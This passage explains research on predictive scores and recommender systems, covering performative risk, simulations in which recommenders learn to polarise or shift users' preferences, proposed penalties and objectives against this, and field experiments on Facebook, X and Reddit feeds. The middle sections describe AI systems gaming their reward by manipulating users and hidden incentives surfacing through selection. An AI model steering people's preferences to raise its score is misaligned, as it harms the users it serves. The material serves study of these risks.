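Whether to spend on better prediction or on more help can depend on costs and goals. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash-transfer programme using survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. A transfer was worth $100, and surveying a household to predict its poverty cost $13. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, extra transfers did far more good than extra surveys but cost nearly eight times as much. A programme that surveyed 20% of households and gave transfers to 5% had about the right balance between the two.

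The researchers then switched to a goal that gives more weight to the poorest. The benefit of a transfer *b* to a household living on *w* became ½[1/*w*² − 1/(*w* + *b*)²]. By this formula, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000. Finding the very poorest therefore mattered much more, and the programme did better by spending much of its initial budget on surveys.

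In German employment records, by contrast, most of the benefit of prediction came from jobseekers' past dealings with the employment agency. Further data added little, so a simple rule might be enough.

### Scores that make themselves true

A risk score can also do harm when it is used to steer help away from the people it identifies as high-risk. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a case based on Austria's plans for scoring jobseekers. One side wants to reserve the best training for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, because they think it would be wasted on those at high risk. The other side wants to put those at highest risk first.

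Suppose 100 people each have a 70% risk of long-term unemployment without training and a 50% risk with it. Few such people received training in the past, so a model fitted to their records predicts a risk of about 70%. If the office withholds training because of this prediction, about 70 stay unemployed and the model looks accurate. If the office trains them all, only about 50 stay unemployed and the model seems to overstate the risk by 20 percentage points. Choosing the policy that makes the model look more accurate would therefore leave about 20 more people unemployed.

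Something like this may have happened in Switzerland. Zezulka and Genin found in administrative data that high-risk jobseekers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to benefit most. Giving them priority would have narrowed the gap between men and women in finding work without raising long-term unemployment overall. The two sides of the debate therefore had no real conflict in this case, but they could not have learned this from a single risk score.

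A risk score can also make the opposite error and rate people as low risk because they already receive help. Pneumonia patients with asthma once appeared to be at low risk of dying because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A doctor who relied on the score to send such patients home would have denied them the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to each person under each option, such as with and without training. Both sides could then see what their policy would achieve. Such predictions are harder to make because they need a randomised trial or strong assumptions about which people are comparable.

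### What a convincing trial would involve

A state could test a dropout score by randomly dividing its schools into three groups. The first would get the scores and extra counsellors, the second would get the same number of extra counsellors without the scores, and the third would get neither. Comparing the first two groups would show what the scores added, which the Georgia State trial could not show. Comparing the second and third would show whether the extra counsellors helped.

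The trial would have to last until the students finished school, and it would need far more students than Georgia State's 964, which gave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on the difference in graduation rates. Cutting that margin to 2 points would take about nine times as many students, and even more if the trial randomized whole schools instead of individual students. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so it could have run such a trial when it launched its system.

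A small trial can easily miss serious harm, so a result that is not statistically significant would not prove the score safe. The state should decide in advance how large a fall in the graduation rate it would tolerate, and call the score safe only if the confidence interval excluded anything worse. It should also apply this test separately to the groups most likely to be harmed. In Colorado, that would have required many more than 170 Black children.

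In child protection, data on the main outcomes should come from outside the agency, as the hospital records did, and researchers should also ask investigated families how the investigation affected them. The result would apply only to the way workers used the score during the trial. If a county later made investigations compulsory above a certain score, it would need a new trial, because the workers in Colorado had been free to disagree with the score.

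## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A recommender is software that picks which posts, videos or articles a user sees. Unlike risk scores in schools and welfare offices, which inform decisions about people, it influences what people come to want. In the late 2010s, computer scientists began to argue that a recommender could learn to change its users' tastes, even if nobody intended it to, because changing them improves the score it is trained on.

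Researchers have tested this argument mostly on simulated users, whose tastes they can set and measure exactly. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platforms' policies and short observation periods limit studies of real users, while simulations can follow long-term effects but depend on their assumptions. A simulation shows what a system could learn to do if people responded as the programmers assumed, but finding out what deployed feeds do to real people takes experiments on the feeds themselves.

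### Two ways to lower the same error

Machine learning usually assumes that people behave the same way whatever a model predicts about them. A model's risk is then its expected loss, or average error, on a fixed population. Performative risk drops that assumption. It is the model's expected loss on people as they are once the model is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write *θ* for the model and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it:

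PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

If *φ* is the model in use today, the performative risk of its replacement splits into a learning part and a steering part:

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

The steering part is the one in square brackets. A training procedure that minimises the total will lower whichever part is easier to lower. Hardt and colleagues point out that the distinction applies to other goals too, so a feed trained on engagement can increase it either by learning what holds people's attention or by changing people so that its posts hold their attention.

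A made-up example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a feed predicts that a user will click on a political post with probability *p* and shows the post more prominently when *p* is higher, so that the share of users who click is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The penalty for each user is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

A company that keeps retraining on its latest data might start by predicting 50%, see 55% of users click, predict 55%, see 57.5% click, and so on until both reach 60%. The average penalty is then 0.24. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point performatively stable and compare it to an echo chamber, because the data the model collects always match its prediction. But if the company predicted 100%, 80% of users would click and the average penalty would be only 0.20. That prediction is 20 percentage points too high and still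 scores better, because a group in which 80% do the same thing is easier to predict than one that splits 60 to 40.

Retraining changed these users' behaviour a lot, since only 30% would have clicked if the feed had predicted no clicks. That change was a by-product, whereas minimising performative risk directly would mean searching for the predictions that make users most predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain mathematical conditions, the most a firm can gain from steering is a constant times its performative power, which measures how much it can change its users' behaviour. A service whose users ignore its ranking can therefore improve its predictions only by learning more about them.

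### Flattering accuracy and Russell's hypothesis

The platform in Shmueli and Tafti's insurance scenario steered deliberately, by using notifications to push drivers towards their predicted phone use. Their formula shows why this makes a poor model look good. The expected squared error of an ordinary prediction is

noise + bias² + variance,

where bias is the gap between the true average and the model's average prediction, and variance is how much the predictions depend on the particular training sample. If the platform also changes behaviour, the error becomes

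new noise + (average push + bias)² + variance.

A system can cancel its model's bias by shifting people's behavior by an equal and opposite amount. Suppose the model predicts 10 minutes of phone use for drivers who would average 7, so the bias is −3. With noise of 4 and variance of 1, the expected squared error is 4 + (−3)² + 1 = 14. If notifications add 3 minutes to the average, the error falls to 5, although the model has not improved. The notifications could reduce the error further by making the drivers behave more alike, which lowers the noise.

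The insurer would have trouble noticing this. It might run an A/B test, which randomly splits users into two groups and treats each differently, but the drivers the platform had pushed would be spread evenly across both groups, so the effect would cancel out. The insurer also couldn't calculate the true error from the misleadingly low one, because it wouldn't know the size of the push or the original noise. It would find out only after buying scores for drivers the platform had left alone.

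In a 2019 passage that Shmueli and Tafti quote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a feed designed to maximise clicks does best by changing its users' preferences so that the users become more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. If so, feeds could radicalise people without anyone at the company planning it.

This is a hypothesis about real feeds. It holds only if extreme users are easier to predict and deployed systems have learned to act on this. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which Russell co-wrote with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues in 2022, acknowledges that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice.

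### Long-run rewards and the next click

Whether a recommender has an incentive to influence its users depends partly on how long a period its reward covers. A recommender trained only on the next click gains nothing from changing what a user will like next month, because later clicks do not count towards the reward for its current choice. A system using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which lead to the most reward, can train on total clicks over a long period. It may then score higher by showing something the user does not much like today, if that makes the user click more later.

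By 2022, companies including YouTube and Meta were working on recommenders of this second kind. They had an ordinary commercial reason to do so, because long-run training can also teach a system not to drive users away by annoying them.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used simulated readers of political content to test whether a recommender would learn to change its users' views. They trained it with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The recommender consistently learned to polarise readers with its early recommendations and then show them content that matched their new views, which they clicked on more reliably.

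Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that withholding data on users' opinions from a recommender would not stop it from learning to change those opinions. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the photos. Their records are identical, but the first is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Opinions therefore affect clicks whether or not the system records them, and a system that learns by trial and error can get more clicks by changing them.

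### How selection restores the incentive

Training a recommender only on the next click may not solve the problem, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They distinguish an incentive that is absent from one that is hidden. If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender could always score better by driving away the users who are harder to predict. A short-sighted training method hides that incentive, but a seemingly harmless change to the method can reveal it.

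One of their tests is a simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next turn. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a turn, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But a learner that trains only on the present turn should defect, because the later point does not count. Defecting is the correct result and shows that the long-run incentive has stayed hidden. Simple short-sighted learners did defect.

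Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Suppose one learner happens to cooperate on two turns in a row, while another defects on both. On the second turn, the first learner scores 0 and the other scores −0.5, so the procedure copies the first. Each learner still trains only on the present turn, but the population fills with cooperators because selection rewards them for what they did earlier. Large populations often failed the test in this way.

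Even without selection, Q-learning set to ignore the future failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. This is probably because the learner usually repeats its last action, so when it cooperates, it tends to have cooperated on the previous turn too. It then wrongly attributes the point earned by the previous choice to the present one.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Whenever the recommender put a topic at the top, readers became more interested in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With selection among 20 recommenders, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the incentive. Some drift was certain because the researchers had programmed readers to respond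 that way, so the finding is that selection increased it.

The proposed remedy was to keep moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

A company could recreate the problem without using population-based training. If it ran ten versions of a feed for three months and kept the one with the most engagement in the final week, it would be selecting for versions that had changed their users in ways that raised engagement, even if every version trained only on the next click. An auditor would need to know how the company chooses between models as well as what each one trains on.

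### Estimating preference shifts and penalising them

Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it, and train it to avoid changes that look suspicious. They tried this on simulated users, each with a preference represented as a point on a scale. At each step, the user saw several items and was more likely to pick those that matched their preference. The preference then shifted towards whatever the user expected to find satisfying, given the kind of items the feed seemed to offer.

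Users in two regions of the scale chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers built in these regions so that long-run training would reward moving users there.

A real company cannot observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer them from 7,500 histories of ten interactions each. The model estimated a user's next preference from what the user had seen and chosen, then predicted the next choice using an assumed rule for how people choose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it pick items for a simulated user, had the model predict the user's choice, added the items and the choice to the history, and repeated the process.

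To tell suspicious changes from harmless ones, they proposed two rough standards: the preferences users started with, and the preferences users would have developed if the feed had picked items at random. The penalised recommenders trained on the sum of three scores for the items they chose, one based on users' preferences at the time and one based on each standard. A recommender that won engagement only by changing users' preferences would do well on the first score and badly on the other two.

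| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next click, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-run training produced the most engagement, but users' eventual choices scored about zero (−0.08) by their initial preferences. With the penalty, they scored 6.21. The next-click system also moved users in the same direction, though less, even though it had no incentive to influence them.

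The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised systems were trained on the same standards used to judge them. The loss of engagement is more informative. The penalised long-run system had 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would give up that much voluntarily.

Those figures also come from training with full access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained on the inferred model instead, the penalty still worked, with a score of 5.61 by initial preferences against −1.24 without it. But the model greatly overestimated the sum of the three scores for the unpenalised system, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised system, its estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model ranked the two systems correctly, but it was less accurate about the one that changed users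 more, where a company would most need a reliable warning.

Real people are also more complicated than simulated users. Their preferences depend on their beliefs about the world, not just their beliefs about what a feed offers, and a company would have to guess how they choose.

### Rewards that ignore changes in preferences

The penalty discourages change itself. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead tried to remove the reward for causing change. Their method starts by marking part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Their main example is users' preferences.

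The designer then chooses a baseline, which is an assumption about how preferences would develop if the system did nothing unusual. For each possible action, the designer calculates the reward as if preferences followed the baseline and the action had all its other normal effects. The system trains on this reward. It can still plan ahead, for example by giving people good recommendations so that they come back, but changing what they like does not increase its reward.

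Suppose a feed shows a user one post a day for two days. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening post and a 30% chance of clicking on an angry political post. Seeing an angry post on the first day raises the chance of clicking on an angry post the next day to 90%. In the baseline, the user's preferences stay as they were on the first day.

| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Clicks counted in training |
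|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Gardening, angry | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Angry, gardening | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Angry, angry | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

Ordinary long-run training picks two angry posts, because the clicks gained on the second day exceed those lost on the first. The path-specific method counts the second angry post at 30%, as if the first had changed nothing, and picks gardening on both days.

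This method does not stop the system from responding to changes that have already happened. If a friend got the user interested in angry politics overnight, the calculation on the second day would start from 90% and the feed would show an angry post. The feed would do the same if it had created that interest itself by showing an angry post by mistake. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage in many cases, but it means that a feed can still benefit from changes it caused by accident.

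They tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news service with three baselines. All three slowed but did not stop the drift in readers' interests, with similar accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, because readers in this simulation always became more interested in what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they kept showing readers the same topics.

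The method therefore makes a system safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since people already encounter pressure from many sides. But they also warn that if the posts that best match someone's present views happen to radicalise that person, a feed designed only to match those views will still radicalise them.

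If real readers behave anything like the simulated ones, any feed will change their preferences to some extent. The incentive to cause such change depends on how a company trains and selects its models.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Freezing preferences ignores that people change anyway. A random feed is not necessarily neutral, because it depends on what is in the library, and a random selection from a site full of angry posts would mostly be angry. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users of the random feed also drifted, but towards the opposite end of the scale from the other users. The calculation also needs a good model of users, because experiments alone cannot supply the figures for more than one step. No experiment can show a user an angry post and then observe what that user would click if they had the preferences of someone who never saw it.

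Later proposals have these problems too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and at each step, with both limits measured against a baseline. This would also limit accidental drift, which the path-specific method does not, but someone still has to choose the baseline and decide how much influence is too much.

Users may also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under some conditions they are better off doing so, even though they consume less content. But they have to notice the drift first, which is hard when it is gradual.

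### Judging a change by preferences that change

Carroll's 2022 results rely on users' initial preferences as a standard, but initial preferences can be bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a man called Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob rates the exposure at −100 at first and at +100 once he believes the theories.

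If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he approves of them once converted. Long-run training therefore favours converting him. If the system uses his initial preferences throughout, the same three rounds score −300, so it doesn't convert him. But if Bob already believes the theories when he signs up, using his initial preferences favours showing him conspiracy theories for ever, even though in this example he would return to his earlier views if the system stopped showing them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

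The ratings alone don't justify letting the original Bob decide, though most people would say he should. The ratings could be the same if the system were encouraging Bob to take up exercise, which he hated at first and later loved, and many people would welcome that change. Other cases are hard to judge even with the full story. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate that life.

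The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either rewards some influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. Making the system more short-sighted helps only partly, because it can remove some incentives to influence people but create others. The same difficulty affects chatbots that learn from users' approval, because a chatbot may already have changed the users who give it.

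This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a formula for harmless influence, but a company does not need one to avoid the clearest abuses. It could refuse to release a feed that changes people in ways they object to both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whether a person's earlier or later self should decide.

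### A predictor that never trains on its consequences

The early simulations concerned small recommenders, but researchers have since proposed removing the incentive from much more capable AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) argues for a system that answers questions with probabilities and never trains on the effects of its answers.

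The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset that records "someone claimed X" separately from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say rather than imitate them. It would be trained to give the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the data under the rules of Bayesian statistics. Developers could not reward it for the effects of its answers or choose between versions by their errors after release. The second restriction rules out the kind of selection that revealed the hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Separate software would check answers for predicted harm before releasing them.

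One objection is that even an honest forecast changes the world once people hear it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor can account for this by estimating what would happen if it gave a particular answer, without being rewarded for the result. In the earlier example of political posts, the only forecast that comes true after the feed acts on it is 60%. Such a predictor would have no incentive to choose 100% to make users more predictable.

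Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if it were issued. A forecast that a bank will probably fail may cause customers to withdraw their money and make it fail, while a reassuring forecast may keep them calm and the bank open. The proposal leaves the choice between such forecasts to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. People can then see how the system steers them, but someone still has to decide which outcomes the rules should favour.

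Another objection is that a capable system might develop goals of its own during training, even if nothing rewards them. Bengio and colleagues answer with a mathematical bound. They group possible predictors by how well each fits the training target and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most that share multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

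The proof does not supply those two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that training does not favour them because it never rewards predictions for their consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number. The researchers also concede that a predictor might have knowledge it cannot express in words, which their method would not fully reveal. The paper sets out requirements for such a system, including for the step that separates claims from facts, but not a finished design.

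The guarantee covers only goals that arise within the predictor, not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Misuse matters most for feeds. Even if a predictor had no incentive to change anyone, a company could use it to find the sequence of posts that would keep a user on the app longest, and then show the user those posts. The company would have an incentive to change the user, and only a check that counted such a change as harm would stop it.

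## Field experiments on the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit

Since 2020, researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of users and compared their opinions with those of users whose feeds stayed the same.

### How an engagement-ranked feed scores posts

A typical engagement-ranked feed estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment on or share each post it could show. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into a score for each post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

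Suppose a user has a 10% chance of clicking on a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For an angry political post, the chances are 6% and 3%. If a comment counts as much as a click, the photo scores 0.11 and ranks above the political post, which scores 0.09. If a comment counts ten times as much, the political post ranks first, with 0.36 to the photo's 0.20. The company can therefore move angry political posts up the feed just by giving comments more weight.

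The weights also affect whose tastes shape other people's feeds. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a mock news site. An article gained one point for a click and up to 100 more if the reader also highlighted it. People with extreme views highlighted more often, so a large highlighting bonus moved the articles they liked up the list, where more moderate readers then clicked on them. People read more extreme and more polarised news when the site combined a large bonus with separate rankings for left, centre and right than when it used neither. The experiment measured what people clicked on, not whether their opinions changed.

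### Measuring hostility between parties

Most of the experiments on real feeds measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters, not disagreement about policy. The usual tool is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A wider gap between the two ratings means more polarisation. Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60 degrees.

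Some researchers combine the thermometer with other questions, such as how comfortable people would be with a friend from the other party. They report changes in the combined index in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

### The studies with Meta in 2020

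Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on three experiments that ran for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

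In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Neither political attitudes nor hostility towards the other party changed significantly.

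In another experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. This cut the proportion of political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that co-led the project. Polarisation again did not change significantly, but participants knew less about the news.

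The third experiment tested the idea that people become more extreme in "echo chambers", where they mostly hear from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. On a typical day, people with the usual feed saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people with the changed feed saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Sources with no clear leaning, rather than the other side, filled more than half of the gap, and users became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

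Showing people fewer like-minded sources for three months had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. For affective polarisation, the sample was large enough to detect a change as small as 0.019 standard deviations. This is fairly strong evidence that the change does little to reduce hostility.

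The result is weaker evidence about feeds in general. In *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (UT Austin News, 2023), Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, the platforms had already existed for years, and people also get information elsewhere. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a large change in the feed may have changed someone's political reading only slightly. Nyhan and colleagues add that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

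### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

The usual feed, which served as the control, changed during the experiments. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

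Using a different Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had lowered the amount in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

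Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the study, that it had been open about the measures. According to Courthouse News, Wagner said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also weakens the findings on attitudes. In the study of like-minded sources, both surveys used to measure attitudes took place after the election, when Facebook's usual feed was probably more cautious than normal, so the results may not apply to the feed it ran in ordinary times. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that platforms, unlike researchers, do not register their plans in advance, so a company could improve its algorithm while knowing it is being studied.

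### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Later researchers avoided this dependence by working without the platforms' cooperation. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active US users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. The Meta study of chronological feeds had only switched it off.

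The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
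| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant except the last (p = 0.061), while none of the effects of switching it off were significant. Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people supported, so a study that measured only those two outcomes would have missed the conservative shift.

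To see what the algorithm favoured, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal ones about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

The accounts people follow may explain why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. Someone who sees an activist's post in the algorithmic feed may follow that activist, and will then keep seeing the activist's posts in the chronological feed. Users who had switched the algorithm on followed a larger number of conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched.

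This explanation is plausible but not proven. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and the researchers had data for fewer than half of them on which accounts they followed. People who chose that feed may also react differently from those who accept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not change the results, but it could not account for personality. A better test would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other, then switch the algorithm off for half of those who had it.

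The experiment also does not show that anyone at X meant to move opinion to the right. It took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content long before he bought it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed. If conservative posts attracted more engagement, ranking by engagement alone could have produced the conservative tilt, but the data cannot rule out a deliberate choice.

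The effect could be a by-product of showing people posts they were likely to engage with, so the result also doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change its users, the way some simulated recommenders did. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, so the feed may have mainly strengthened leanings that people already had.

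### Moving hostile posts up and down

Both feeds in that experiment were X's own. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the researchers' own ranking on 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. It classed posts with at least four of them as hostile.

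After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group. After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both estimates are imprecise, but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which makes the results somewhat more credible.

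The first change cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about equally large. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding divisive content does more harm than removing it does good, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish it.

In surveys inside the feed, the anger and sadness people reported also changed by about four to five points on a 100-point scale, but these changes had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

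Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This suggests that a company could show fewer of the hostile posts without losing much business, although a study of this size could have missed a small loss.

### Five alternative rankings

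The longest of these experiments was *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It used a similar browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people over six months, starting shortly before the 2024 election. A control group kept the usual feeds, and the others received one of five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers.

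One ranking moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same but also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable. The last added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

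Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, because people felt both warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Piccardi and colleagues' figure of 2.11 degrees covers only warmth towards the other side, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Only two of the five rankings produced statistically significant reductions individually. The ranking that also moved down insults and outrage produced a reduction of 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news produced a reduction of 0.044. The other three estimates were also reductions, but the experiment was too small to show which ranking was best.

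Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees to reversing about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the new rankings reversed around 6% of the total rise of about 24 degrees over those decades. The result was also only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had a consistent result, which makes this one more believable.

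People spent about 19 seconds a day longer on X, but 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed. The result for X suggests that a company's existing ranking is not always the best even for keeping people on the site, so reducing hostility won't necessarily cost the company money.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. This was mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes, perhaps because bad news is unpleasant and because these rankings displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down the feed did not make experiences significantly worse. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for political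 violence did not change significantly.

These last results matter because polarisation is partly a stand-in for other harms. Many people worry that it will lead to violence or weaken democracy, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence of such a link. If those scholars are right, a feed that makes people 1.5 degrees less polarised may not prevent much harm.

### What trials of individual users miss

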